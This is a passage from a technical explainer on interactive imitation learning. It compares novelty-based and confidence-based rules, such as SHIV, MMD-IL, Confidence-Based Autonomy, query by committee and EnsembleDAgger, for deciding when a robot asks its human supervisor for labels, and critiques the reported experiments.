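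When confidence alone decides which states get labels, retraining can also preserve an error indefinitely. The policy is confident around (4, 3), so the supervisor never labels those states. The next policy trains without those labels and is likely to make the same confident error. Ordinary DAgger requires more labels, but the supervisor would label every state on the drive, which could correct the error in the next round.

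Laskey supports the objection with his own driving experiments, in which SHIV classified fewer risky states as safe than margin and committee rules did. He also cites Burbidge and colleagues, who found that query by committee can do worse than random selection when training and test distributions differ.

### When a committee does worse than chance

Burbidge and colleagues had a learner fit a curve to noisy measurements. The true curve was 1 − x + x², plus a cubic term whose size they varied. The learner could fit only parabolas, so it could match the true curve perfectly only when the cubic term was zero. It chose 100 values of x, one at a time, and received a label for each.

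One version chose values at random. The other trained a committee of five models, each on all but a different fifth of the labelled data, and chose the value, out of 1,000 candidates, where their predictions varied most. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table gives the mean squared error after 100 labels, multiplied by 1,000, for the larger of the two cubic terms they tried.

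| Standard deviation of the noise | No cubic term: random | No cubic term: committee | Cubic term: random | Cubic term: committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 6.11 | 46.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 3.44 | 41.8 |
| 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 3.11 | 41.3 |

When a parabola could match the curve, using the committee's choices instead of random ones made little practical difference. The committee's error was smaller in the noiseless case, but both errors were below 10⁻²⁸, about the size of a computer's rounding errors. When a parabola couldn't match the curve, the committee's error was roughly 8 to 13 times as large as the error from random choices.

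Disagreement within a committee estimates only variance, which is one of the three parts of a prediction's expected squared error. The other two are noise in the labels and squared bias. Variance is how much the prediction would change with different training data, and bias is how far the average prediction, over many possible training sets, is from the truth. If every committee member is a parabola and the true function is not, they can all be wrong in the same way, as the three classifiers were at (4, 3).

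The committee's choices also changed the training distribution. Fitted parabolas tend to disagree most near the ends of the range, and labels concentrated there make the model fit the ends at the expense of the middle, where most of the test points were. This does little harm if the true function is a parabola, because a parabola that is correct at the ends is then correct everywhere, but otherwise a better fit at the ends means a worse fit in the middle.

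The result supports Laskey's objection only in part. The training and test distributions differed because the committee chose unusual points. The test distribution never changed, and no policy influenced which inputs came next. Burbidge and colleagues also measured how well the learner did after 100 labels, not whether disagreement identifies the states in which it errs. A novelty rule that favoured unusual points might have distorted the fit in a similar way, but they didn't test one.

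A second experiment, with high noise and the cubic term included, was more favorable to committees. The researchers varied the flexibility of the model from a straight line to a ninth-order polynomial. Random choice was better for straight lines and parabolas, but the committee was better from the fourth order up, where a model fitted to randomly chosen points began to follow the noise. On a dataset of Boston house prices, an overly flexible model again affected the committee much less, although the lowest error came from the simplest model, where random choice was slightly better. Modern robot policies are usually very flexible, so the warning about rigid models may apply less to them. The experiment doesn't show how committees of such policies behave in states far from the data.

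### Familiar states near the boundary

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) distinguishes two situations in which a robot needs help. An *unfamiliar* state is very different from every demonstrated state. In an *ambiguous* state, the robot can't choose between actions with certainty, often because the supervisor took different actions in similar states.

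The example contains ambiguous states if the two clusters are wide enough to overlap around the origin. A state at (0.1, 0) then has many training states around it, some labelled left and some right. It is 0.1 from the boundary, the policy gives steering right a probability of 52%, and the entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. A confidence rule would query the supervisor here, but a novelty rule would not.

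Whether the query is useful depends on why the policy is unsure. Sometimes the data are dense enough for the state to count as familiar but too sparse to show exactly where the supervisor's action changes. Suppose demonstrations lie 10 cm apart across the lane, and the supervisor steers right at an offset of 40 cm and left at 50 cm. If the robot treats a state as novel only when it is more than 30 cm from the nearest example, no state between those two is novel, but the supervisor could switch anywhere between them. Each query at the midpoint halves the gap, so three queries narrow it to 1.25 cm.

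This halving explains why active learning can work so well. Burbidge and colleagues recount that in the original query-by-committee problems, the error fell exponentially with the number of queries, but only as a power law when the inputs to label were chosen at random. In those problems, the model class was correct and the inputs came from a fixed distribution.

Other queries near the boundary achieve little. If an obstacle stands in the middle of an empty space, the supervisor may pass it on the left one time and on the right the next. More labels won't resolve the inconsistency, because both answers are correct. Chernova and Veloso point out that such demonstrations create a region where confidence stays low and the robot keeps asking. They later extended their method to recognise these regions and represent the choice between actions explicitly in the policy.

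A third cause is information that the supervisor has and the robot lacks. Suppose the human can see that a parked car's indicator is flashing, but the robot's camera doesn't pick it up. Two states that look identical to the robot then require different actions, and more labels don't reduce the policy's uncertainty. But if the human takes the wheel at each query, every query is still useful, because the human knows which action is right.

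The best queries for learning can also differ from the best queries for preventing accidents. Suppose a state is near the boundary but far from most other states. Its label would reveal little about them, so a rule that gives more weight to dense regions would choose a different state. That makes sense for learning from few labels, but a robot about to act in the outlying state has more reason to ask there.

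### Confidence-Based Autonomy is a mixed rule

The method that Chernova and Veloso developed, Confidence-Based Autonomy, checks for both kinds of state. In each state, the classifier gives an action and a confidence c, and the robot measures the distance d to the nearest demonstrated state. It acts on its own only if

c > τ_conf and d < τ_dist

and otherwise stops and asks for a demonstration. A novel state therefore triggers a request however confident the classifier is. Laskey cites the method as an example of a confidence measure, which suits its name but leaves out the distance test.

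Chernova and Veloso added that test because they had noticed that confidence doesn't always track similarity to the training data. If the training states form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty centre. For instance, a single bell curve fitted to the ring peaks there.

The robot calculates both thresholds from the demonstrations. The distance threshold is three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour. To set the confidence threshold, the robot trains a classifier on part of the data and averages the classifier's confidence on the held-out states it misclassifies. It does this separately for each decision boundary, because a threshold that suits one may be too strict or too lax at another. If the classifier makes no errors on the held-out data, the confidence threshold is zero.

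With the two tight clusters, the classifier would make no such errors, so the confidence test would not flag any state. The distance test would still flag (4, 3).

The researchers tested the method in a simulated highway with three traffic lanes and two shoulders. The learner's car travelled at 60 mph among slower traffic and could keep its lane or move one lane left or right. Its policy used Gaussian mixture models, which represent each action's training states as a sum of bell curves. The researchers compared five ways of choosing demonstrations, all starting with the same 300 demonstrations. The collision rate is the share of 1,000 test steps that the learner's car spent in contact with another car.

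| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The robot, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The robot, with a threshold for each boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher, only to correct errors | 547 | 0% |
| The robot, with a threshold for each boundary, plus the teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

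Separate thresholds halved the number of demonstrations. But when the robot stopped asking for help, it was still causing collisions, typically by merging too close to another car. Only the teacher's corrections eliminated these collisions. Some wrong actions apparently passed both tests, and the researchers attribute such errors mostly to a classifier that generalises too far.

The full method took 156 more demonstrations than corrections alone. Chernova and Veloso attribute the difference to false alarms, which are requests in states where the robot would have chosen the correct action anyway. But the requests prevented errors during training. The robot collided 188 times, compared with 278 times with corrections alone.

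The evidence is limited. The only teacher was one of the researchers, and the simulator paused whenever the robot asked for help, which real traffic would not do. None of the five methods used the distance test or the confidence test alone, so the experiment can't show which test was responsible for the useful requests.

The choice of model makes confidence and novelty even harder to separate. In the Gaussian mixture model that Chernova and Veloso use, confidence falls with distance from the centre of each bell curve, so it partly measures novelty. They consider this a drawback because it leaves large areas of low confidence far from where the actions overlap, and they note that support vector machines (classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin) don't share it. The same behaviour would be an advantage for a robot that might drift to (4, 3).

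### Asking about the novel or the uncertain

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, also treated novelty and uncertainty as separate reasons to ask. They proposed two approaches in which the learning system requests specific demonstrations expected to be informative about something novel or uncertain to it. They report that the requests improved generalisation and reduced the expert's work.

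Their earlier paper, *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (2010), shows how the distinction applies when the robot learns something other than a direct choice of action. They used expert examples to teach Crusher, an off-road vehicle, a *cost function*, which rates how undesirable it is to drive over each patch of ground. A planner uses these ratings to find a route. If the vehicle has never encountered mud, it may give mud a low cost just because mud is as flat as a road, and the rating may show no sign of doubt. If the demonstrations include routes both through and around tall grass, the vehicle is familiar with grass but may still be unsure of its cost. A demonstration near mud would supply information the vehicle lacks altogether, while one near grass would help only if the expert had a consistent reason for the earlier choices and the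 vehicle's sensors could detect it.

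## How does SHIV use novelty to decide when to ask?

SHIV, short for "SVM-based reduction in human intervention", is a version of DAgger in which the robot requests labels for only some of the states it visits. Laskey and his colleagues introduced it in 2016, and the explicit contrast between novelty and estimator-centric confidence comes from their work. They argued that because a model's confidence depends on its training data, a robot that keeps reaching new states should decide when to ask based on how novel each state is. SHIV builds on MMD-IL, an earlier algorithm that also used novelty to choose queries.

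### MMD-IL, the predecessor

In 2013, Kim and Pineau, in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, set out to fix two drawbacks of DAgger. It lets a half-trained policy carry out dangerous actions, and it needs a label for every state. Their robot keeps a separate dataset and a separate policy for each round of training. At every step it does the following:

1. It measures how far the current state is from each dataset and picks the policy whose dataset is closest.
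2. If even the closest dataset is further away than a threshold α, it queries the supervisor. Otherwise it carries out the policy's action.
3. After a query, it compares the supervisor's action with the policy's. If they differ by more than a threshold γ, it carries out the supervisor's action and stores the state and action in a new dataset. If not, it carries out its own action and stores nothing.

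At the end of the round, the algorithm trains a new policy on the new dataset alone, so each policy specialises in states where the earlier ones went wrong.

The distance in step 1 is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. Kim and Pineau treat the current state as a sample of one. The calculation uses a *kernel*, a function that rates how similar two states are. With the common Gaussian kernel, the rating is

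k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²))

where σ is the *kernel width*. Two identical states have a similarity of 1. At a distance of σ the similarity is 0.61, and at 3σ it is only 0.01. The discrepancy between a state x and a dataset D is then

MMD(x, D) = √(1 − 2a(x) + c)

where a(x) is the average similarity between x and the states in D, and c is the average similarity between all pairs of states in D. Suppose c = 0.6. A state with an average similarity of 0.7 to the data has a discrepancy of 0.45, and one with an average similarity of 0.1 has a discrepancy of 1.18. If α = 0.5, the robot queries the supervisor only in the less similar state.

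Within one dataset, c is the same for every state, so the ranking depends only on a(x). Up to a constant factor, a(x) is a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bell curve on each training state and averages the curves' heights at the current state. It is high where training states are common and low where they are rare.

Kim and Pineau tested MMD-IL on a simulated car that had to speed up from 2 to 7 metres per second and hold that speed. Each state consisted of the target speed, the current speed and the positions of the two pedals. After one round and about 200 queries, MMD-IL did much better than DAgger, which needed at least 800 labels to come close.

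The novelty score doesn't fully explain this result. DAgger's car sometimes reached more than 16 metres per second, while MMD-IL's supervisor could prevent such speeds by taking over. MMD-IL also had several policies to choose from, while DAgger had to fit one policy to all the data. Kim and Pineau varied the depth of the decision trees used as policies, and DAgger stopped improving at a depth of about seven, where it still earned less reward than MMD-IL with trees of depth three.

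Their second test used a robotic wheelchair in a corridor with obstacles and, in some runs, a pedestrian. With only static obstacles, the wheelchair could drive without help after the third round with MMD-IL and the seventh with DAgger. But to protect the pedestrian, Kim and Pineau set α to zero, so the supervisor monitored every step. Novelty helped the robot choose among its policies, but it didn't reduce the number of queries. The test is better evidence for letting the supervisor take over, because under DAgger the human had to give corrections without seeing their effect, and the wheelchair ended up wiggling.

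### From a density to a boundary

Laskey kept the idea of asking in novel states, but SHIV trains a single policy, and its supervisor labels states after the drive instead of taking over. He also wanted a novelty measure that works for states with thousands of coordinates, where he argued a kernel density estimate would fail.

His reason is that the data needed to estimate a density can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. One of SHIV's tests used states with 22 coordinates. If each coordinate varied evenly and independently over its range, a box covering half the range of every coordinate would contain about one state in 4.2 million.

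A narrow kernel would then make every training state similar only to itself. Both a(x) and c would be close to zero, and the MMD would be about 1 for almost any new state, so it would barely distinguish a slightly unusual state from a very unusual one. A wider kernel avoids this but makes nearby regions harder to tell apart.

Estimating density is usually easier with real data than in this example, because coordinates tend to vary together. Camera images of a road may have thousands of pixels each, but they differ mainly in the car's position, its heading and the shape of the road. The exponential growth is a worst case, so it doesn't show how badly a density estimate performs on a particular robot.

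Instead of estimating the density everywhere, a robot can find a region that contains most of the data. To decide whether to ask, it only needs to know whether the state is familiar. In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should never solve a more general problem than necessary. They also point out that a density may not exist, for example if all the data lie on a thin surface, and that its values depend on the coordinates used to measure the states. Finding a region avoids both problems.

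### The One-Class SVM

The method developed by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues is now known as the One-Class SVM. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes of examples, but this one has a single class, the training states, and finds a boundary around most of them. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* describes the goal as finding a simple region such that a new state falls outside it with probability at most ν, a chosen number between 0 and 1.

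The method first represents each state x as a point Φ(x) in an abstract *feature space*, chosen so that the dot product of two points equals the similarity of the two states:

Φ(x)·Φ(x′) = k(x, x′)

The algorithm doesn't have to compute these points, because it needs only their dot products. The similarity of a state to itself is 1, so all the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, with similar states close together.

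The algorithm then looks for a plane that cuts off a cap of the sphere with most of the training points in it. The further the plane is from the origin, the smaller the cap and the smaller the region of familiar states. With n training states, the plane comes from the following problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The vector w is perpendicular to the plane, whose distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. Making ‖w‖ small and ρ large therefore moves the plane away from the origin. The number ξᵢ is zero if training state i is inside the region, and otherwise measures how far the state falls short. The objective includes a penalty of ξᵢ/(νn) for each state.

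This rate determines how many training states end up outside. Suppose the algorithm raises ρ by a tiny amount δ. The last term improves the total by δ, but each state already outside adds δ/(νn) to the cost. Raising ρ is worthwhile as long as fewer than νn states are outside. With 2,000 training states and ν = 0.1, the algorithm keeps tightening the boundary until about 200 states are on or beyond it. Schölkopf and his co-authors prove that at most a share ν of the training states can be outside and that, under mild conditions, the share approaches ν as the data grow. (Laskey equates ν with the share that the region holds, but it is the share left out.)

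The solution gives each training state a weight αᵢ between 0 and 1/(νn), and the weights add up to 1. A new state x is inside the region if

Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

Many of the weights are usually zero. The states with non-zero weights are the *support vectors*, and they alone determine the boundary.

This formula closely resembles a kernel density estimate. If every weight were 1/n, the sum would be exactly a(x), and Schölkopf's team notes that this happens as ν approaches 1. At ν = 0.1, a single state can have up to ten times that weight, and states deep inside the data often have zero weight. The One-Class SVM is therefore a reweighted density estimate with a threshold chosen by the algorithm. It still measures similarity by distance across all coordinates, so the argument about dimensions doesn't prove that it will work better than MMD.

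### What the kernel width does

Suppose the car has just two training states, at 0 and 20 cm from the centre of the lane. By symmetry, each has a weight of ½. The threshold ρ is the score at either example, and the midpoint at 10 cm may or may not reach it:

| Kernel width σ | Threshold ρ | Score at 10 cm | Is 10 cm familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.50 | 0.14 | No |
| 20 cm | 0.80 | 0.88 | Yes |

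The narrow kernel puts the examples in two separate regions, and the robot would ask for help between them, while the wide kernel puts them in one continuous region. When states have many coordinates, a wide kernel also includes states off to the side of the examples. If σ is very large, the region approaches a ball around the data, which may include states quite unlike any demonstration.

The kernel width also affects whether a small group of outliers can make nearby states look familiar, the problem Laskey raised with nearest-neighbour distance. In a toy example with a few stray points in one corner, Schölkopf and colleagues found that those points barely affected the boundary when ν and σ were both 0.5, but did affect it when they reduced either to 0.1. The One-Class SVM can therefore ignore outliers, but only if the designer chooses suitable values for ν and σ.

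### Two regions instead of one

A boundary around the training data can't identify states where the policy errs despite having data there. For instance, a linear policy may be unable to represent how the supervisor takes a sharp bend, no matter how many laps include it. Laskey also considers supervisor labels that are so noisy or inconsistent that no policy can match them all.

Schölkopf and colleagues met a similar limitation when they used their method to find mislabelled images in a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary image of a 7 is not an outlier, even if it is labelled 1. They therefore added the label to the description of each image, so that an ordinary 7 labelled 1 would look unusual.

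After training the policy, SHIV runs it on all the training states and compares its actions with the supervisor's labels. It then fits two One-Class SVMs, one to the states where the policy was right (the *success region*) and one to the states where it was wrong (the *error region*). For continuous actions, the designer has to choose how large a difference counts as wrong.

The robot acts without a label only if the state is inside the success region and outside the error region:

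| Inside the success region? | Inside the error region? | Does the robot query? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

The signs in Laskey's formulas are inconsistent, but this rule matches his description of carving holes around known errors in the familiar region.

In all the SHIV experiments, ν was 0.1 for the success region and 0.001 for the error region. The smaller value makes sense for errors because the robot should treat nearly every known error as a warning. With ν at 0.1 for the success region, about a tenth of states would fall outside it even if the policy made no errors and visited the same kinds of states as in its training data. The robot would therefore still ask for help sometimes, however much it had learned.

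SHIV queries the supervisor in novel states, but it can also do so in a familiar state if the policy made errors on similar states. It relies on errors that the supervisor's labels have already revealed rather than on the policy's confidence. It will therefore flag a familiar state where the policy is confidently wrong, provided that the same error shows up in the training data.

A large neural network can often match every training label, including the noisy ones. SHIV's error region would then be empty, and only novelty would trigger queries. The check for training errors is therefore most useful for simple policies that can't fit their training data.

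It can also lead to repeated requests that achieve little. If the policy can't represent the sharp bend, more labels from there may not fix its errors, and the robot will request them again each round. The same can happen where the supervisor gave conflicting labels.

### Driving and grasping with fewer labels

A round of SHIV is the same as a round of DAgger, except that the supervisor labels only the states the rule flags, and the algorithm refits both regions along with the policy. Laskey compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator and a grasping simulator.

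The driving task used random tracks with five to seven straight sides. The car could steer 15 degrees left or right, or go straight. The policy's input was a bird's-eye image, reduced to 27,926 numbers that describe the directions of edges in the image, and a linear SVM chose among the three actions. When the car left the track, the simulator counted a crash and put the car back near where it had left.

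The supervisor was a program that searched a short way ahead for a good steering action. It averaged 5.4 crashes a lap, so a learner that copied it perfectly would crash about as often. After two laps of demonstrations, each algorithm ran for six rounds on each of 40 tracks. SHIV needed 71% fewer queries than DAgger to get close to the supervisor's performance.

In the grasping task, a simulated arm had to reach a target object on a crowded table without knocking other objects off. The state had 22 coordinates: the positions and angles of six objects, three joint angles and the opening of the gripper. A human gave one demonstration with a game controller and then supplied labels round by round until the robot completed the task without failures. SHIV matched DAgger's performance with 64% fewer labels, averaged over eight trials.

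The actions here were continuous, and Laskey set the limit on acceptable error at the policy's median error. If SHIV recalculated this median each round, about half the training states would always exceed it and be placed in the error set, even after the policy had become very accurate. A fixed limit based on how much error the task can tolerate would avoid this.

In his thesis, Laskey mentions a third test, in which a physical robot inserted a surgical needle. He gives no separate result for it, only the overall claim that SHIV reduced queries by up to 70%.

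These savings are large, but they don't show how much novelty contributed. DAgger, the baseline, requires a label for every state, even though consecutive images from a moving car are nearly identical. A learner that requested a label for every third image would use 67% fewer labels in each round and might learn almost as much. Laskey didn't include a learner that chose states at random or at regular intervals, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of asking in the right states from the benefit of skipping near-duplicates.

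### How sensitive is SHIV to σ?

Laskey then varied the kernel width of the success region in the driving task, again with six rounds on 40 tracks. The last column gives each total as a share of the labels requested at σ = 1, where the robot asked for help almost all the time.

| Kernel width σ | Average crashes | Labels requested | Share of the labels at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4,122 | 100% |
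| 50 | 5.7 | 3,864 | 94% |
| 150 | 5.9 | 1,859 | 45% |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1,524 | 37% |
| 250 | 6.3 | 1,536 | 37% |
| 350 | 13.2 | 521 | 13% |

In this table, the saving at σ = 200, the value used in the main experiment, is 63%. It need not match the 71% above, because the table compares total requests after six rounds, while the 71% is based on the labels needed to reach a given performance.

Laskey concludes that SHIV is robust to the choice of σ, since values from 150 to 250 gave similar results, and this is true within that range. Raising σ from 1 to 200 saved 2,598 labels and added 0.3 crashes, which may be within the noise. But somewhere between 250 and 350, the number of crashes more than doubled. Without such a table, a designer can't tell how close a chosen value is to that point.

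With ν = 0.1, the robot should flag about a tenth of states even when nothing about them has changed. If the robot visited a similar number of states at every setting, it asked in about 13% of them at σ = 350 (the last row), little more than that minimum. The success region had probably grown so large that it included most of the states the car reached by drifting. Laskey describes the result of a poor choice as a return to offline imitation learning, in which the robot gets hardly any labels for its own mistakes.

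The right value also depends on the task. The SHIV experiments used 200 for driving and 6 for grasping because distances between states are on different scales. Representing the images with different features would change the scale again.

He chose the values by trial, running SHIV once for three rounds with each candidate and measuring the surrogate loss. Measuring this loss requires the supervisor's action in each scored state, and the reported savings don't include these labels. At σ = 200, the robot requested about 250 labels per round, so trying six values for three rounds each would take about 4,500 labels, more than the whole six-round experiment used at σ = 1.

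The labels needed to choose σ mattered little to Laskey, whose supervisor in the driving task was a program and who could use the same σ on 40 tracks. They would matter much more to someone teaching a robot a single task by hand, who might need more labels to choose σ than SHIV would save.

### Novelty against confidence on 50 tracks

To compare SHIV's rule with other ways of choosing queries, Laskey ran five rules on 50 driving tracks. The policy had trained only on the two initial laps, and each rule judged the states that the car visited on its first drive. The rules flagged a state as risky under these conditions:

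| Rule | When it flagged a state |
|---|---|
| Margin | The state was closer to the decision boundary than the average misclassified training state |
| Committee | Three linear SVMs, each trained on 80% of the data, did not all agree |
| MMD | The state's score passed a threshold that would flag a tenth of states |
| Plain One-Class SVM | The state was outside a single region fitted to the training data |
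| SHIV | The state was outside the success region or inside the error region |

Both One-Class SVM rules missed significantly fewer risky states than the margin, committee and MMD rules. SHIV missed the fewest, at about half the rate of MMD.

MMD also measures novelty, yet Laskey groups it with the two confidence rules among the methods that did worse than SHIV. MMD used the same kernel and kernel width as SHIV, so the way each method turns similarities into a decision must have made a considerable difference. The experiment therefore supports SHIV's novelty measure more than it supports novelty in general.

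The experiment also measured only false negatives, the risky states that a rule failed to flag. A rule that flagged every state would miss none of them and rank first. Even a rule that flagged 80% of states at random would miss only about 20% of the risky ones. A fair comparison would require knowing how many safe states each rule flagged, or setting all five rules to make the same number of queries. Elsewhere in the chapter, Laskey claims that his approach produces fewer false positives than estimator-centric measures, but this experiment provides no evidence about needless queries.

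This omission particularly affects the comparison between SHIV and the plain One-Class SVM. SHIV fits its success region to fewer states and then removes the error region from it. Both changes tend to produce more queries, so SHIV would miss somewhat fewer states even if the error region were in the wrong place.

The thresholds put the margin rule at a disadvantage. Suppose the policy misclassified four training states, at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 from the boundary. The threshold would be their average distance, 0.3, so the rule would treat the states at 0.4 and 0.5 as safe, although the policy is known to err on both. A threshold of 0.6 would have flagged all four states but caused more false alarms. Even then, the rule might have missed errors far from the boundary, as in the example of the car at (4, 3), but the comparison doesn't show how many of its misses were that far away.

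The committee was weak because it had only three members, all linear, and any two of them shared at least 60% of the training data.

The tuning also favoured SHIV. Laskey searched for the kernel width that worked best for SHIV on this task, then used it for MMD too. He set the margin threshold with a fixed formula and gave the committee no adjustable threshold.

Finally, the experiment covered a single drive by a policy that had not yet retrained on its own mistakes. This is a good test of how a cloned policy drifts away from the demonstrations, and novelty measures should do well there because so many states are new. By the sixth round, the training data would include many states from the policy's own drives, so more of the remaining errors would be in familiar states. For those errors, the error region or a confidence measure might be more useful than novelty.

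### Computation and the choice of settings

Laskey acknowledges that SHIV is hard to scale. SHIV has to refit both regions in every round as the data accumulate. Fitting a One-Class SVM takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training states in the worst case, although a faster algorithm by Schölkopf and others takes roughly quadratic time in practice.

Judging a new state takes less computation with a One-Class SVM than with MMD-IL, because the SVM compares it only with the support vectors, while MMD-IL compares it with every stored state. But at least a share ν of the training states are guaranteed to be support vectors, so with ν = 0.1 and a million states, the robot would need at least 100,000 comparisons for each decision. Laskey suggests approximating the kernel to reduce the computation.

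He also leaves open how to choose the kernel width σ automatically. Schölkopf and colleagues had noted in 2000 that practitioners couldn't use their method as a ready-made tool without a way to choose this width. The choice is harder for a robot because the best width also depends on how sharply the supervisor's actions change from state to state, which the robot can't find out without asking for more labels.

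## Is disagreement within an ensemble novelty or confidence?

Query by committee treats disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same task, as a sign of low confidence. Roboticists often use the same calculation to detect novel states. ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method for deciding when a robot should hand over to a human, calls an ensemble's variance "novelty".

Strictly speaking, disagreement is a confidence measure, because the robot computes it from the models' outputs without comparing the state with the training data. But all the models are trained on the same demonstrations, so they should give similar outputs where demonstrations are common and may differ where there are none. If they do differ there, disagreement also detects novelty, and the robot doesn't have to store the data or choose a distance metric.

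### Two reasons to be unsure

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so it is related to novelty. If the human never drove 80 cm from the centre of the lane, the policy's steering there is a guess, and a few demonstrations would resolve the uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is unrelated to novelty. It comes from variation in the supervisor's actions, such as passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and more demonstrations don't remove it.

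An ensemble can separate the two when each member gives a probability for every action. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use the standard formula:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

where H is the entropy. Here is how it works for two members that choose between left and right:

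| Each member's probability of steering left | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After many demonstrations at the obstacle, both members have learned that the human goes left or right equally often, so each predicts 50–50. If one member is instead certain of left and the other of right, the average prediction is still 50–50, but the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. If both are certain of right, the formula gives zero even when both are wrong, as with the committee at (4, 3).

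For steering angles, the disagreement score is often the variance of the members' outputs. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the supervisor's actions. If the human avoids an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half, every member will steer roughly straight ahead, into the obstacle, and the variance will be close to zero. That is correct as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, since the members have plenty of data, but it gives no warning of the collision.

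### Three lines through the same data

Suppose the state is a single number x, the demonstrations lie between 0 and 1, and the supervisor's action there is roughly x. An ensemble has three members, each a straight line through the origin, with slopes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

| State | Outputs | Standard deviation | Outputs clipped at 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.04 |
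| x = 5 | 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 | 0.41 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

At x = 5, far outside the data, the members disagree ten times as much as at x = 0.5. A robot that asks its supervisor for help whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 would ask there.

Now suppose the steering wheel has a limited range, so the designer clips every output above 1 to 1. All three members then give the same output at x = 5, so they disagree less there than in the middle of the training data, even though the state is as novel as before. Disagreement therefore tracks novelty only when the members extrapolate differently.

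Even without clipping, the standard deviation in this example is about 0.08 times the absolute value of x, so it measures distance from zero. If the demonstrations had been between 2 and 3, the same lines would have a standard deviation of 0.20 at x = 2.5, inside that range, and only 0.04 at x = 0.5, well outside it.

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) shows how much the signal can vary in practice. The method it examines rewards a learner for staying in states where an ensemble of cloned policies agrees, and penalises it when the ensemble's variance exceeds a threshold taken from the upper end of the variances on the demonstrations. When learners' actions followed a Beta distribution, which has fixed upper and lower limits, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so these learners were rewarded almost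 everywhere. They may have stayed near the demonstrations, in which case the ensemble was right, but a designer couldn't tell this from the low variance alone.

### EnsembleDAgger

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used an ensemble to decide who controls the robot during DAgger's training rounds. The policy acts only if it passes two tests:

- The *doubt rule* requires the variance of the members' actions to be at most χ.
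- The *discrepancy rule* requires the squared distance between their average action and the supervisor's action to be at most τ.

The discrepancy rule comes from SafeDAgger, an earlier variant of DAgger. Applying it exactly requires the supervisor's action at every step. This wasn't a problem for Menda and colleagues, who weren't trying to reduce the number of labels. A robot that must decide whether to ask the supervisor can use only the doubt rule, because it can compute the variance without the supervisor.

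One might expect the discrepancy rule to be the better safeguard, since it measures the policy's actual error. The experiments went the other way.

The simpler task was to balance a simulated pendulum. The supervisor was a mathematical controller, and the policy was an ensemble of ten networks. For a fair comparison, the researchers set χ and τ so that both rules let the policy act in the same share of possible states. Under the doubt rule, these clustered around the labelled states. Under the discrepancy rule, they were scattered, and many lay far from any labelled state, in places where the learned function happened to cross the supervisor's. The policy may be badly wrong one step after such a coincidence.

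The researchers then ran the pendulum with fixed thresholds, for six rounds and 30 repetitions. Under the doubt rule, the pendulum never left the region from which the supervisor could bring it back to balance. Under the discrepancy rule, it sometimes left that region at both values of τ they tried. The stricter value reduced these failures but slowed learning. The doubt rule still trained the better policy, although the comparison was no longer even because the discrepancy rule let the policy act in a region many times larger.

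The harder task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 18 state variables and six motor commands. Each rule was tested at five thresholds. A looser threshold gives the policy more practice but lowers the joint score of the policy and supervisor during training. For the same loss of joint score, the doubt rule trained a better policy than the discrepancy rule. Applying both rules raised the joint score, as expected when the policy acts less often, and in one of the five settings it also trained a slightly better policy than the doubt rule alone.

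The variance behaved like a novelty measure, at least in the pendulum task, where the researchers could plot it. They didn't compare it with an actual novelty measure, such as distance to the nearest labelled state. They argue that neural networks work better with many coordinates and large datasets than most methods that compare a state with stored examples, which is the difficulty SHIV ran into. That is a good practical reason to use an ensemble, but the experiments don't show that it detects novelty any better.

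### The safety-margin assumption

Even a perfect novelty measure indicates danger only if novelty and danger are correlated. Menda and colleagues therefore assume that the supervisor keeps a safety margin. If a human never drives within half a metre of a crash barrier, the demonstrations include no states that close to one, so those states are novel. They are also where a small steering error does the most harm. A car that hands over control when its doubt is high will then do so near barriers, even though nobody has specified where the barriers are.

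The assumption that unfamiliar places are the dangerous ones can fail in either direction. If the human never drove across an empty car park because the route didn't go that way, the car will ask for help there even though there is nothing to hit. The failure is more serious on a narrow bridge that the human crosses on every lap. The ensemble members agree there because the bridge is familiar, so the car doesn't ask for help, but an error of 20 cm may put it in the river.

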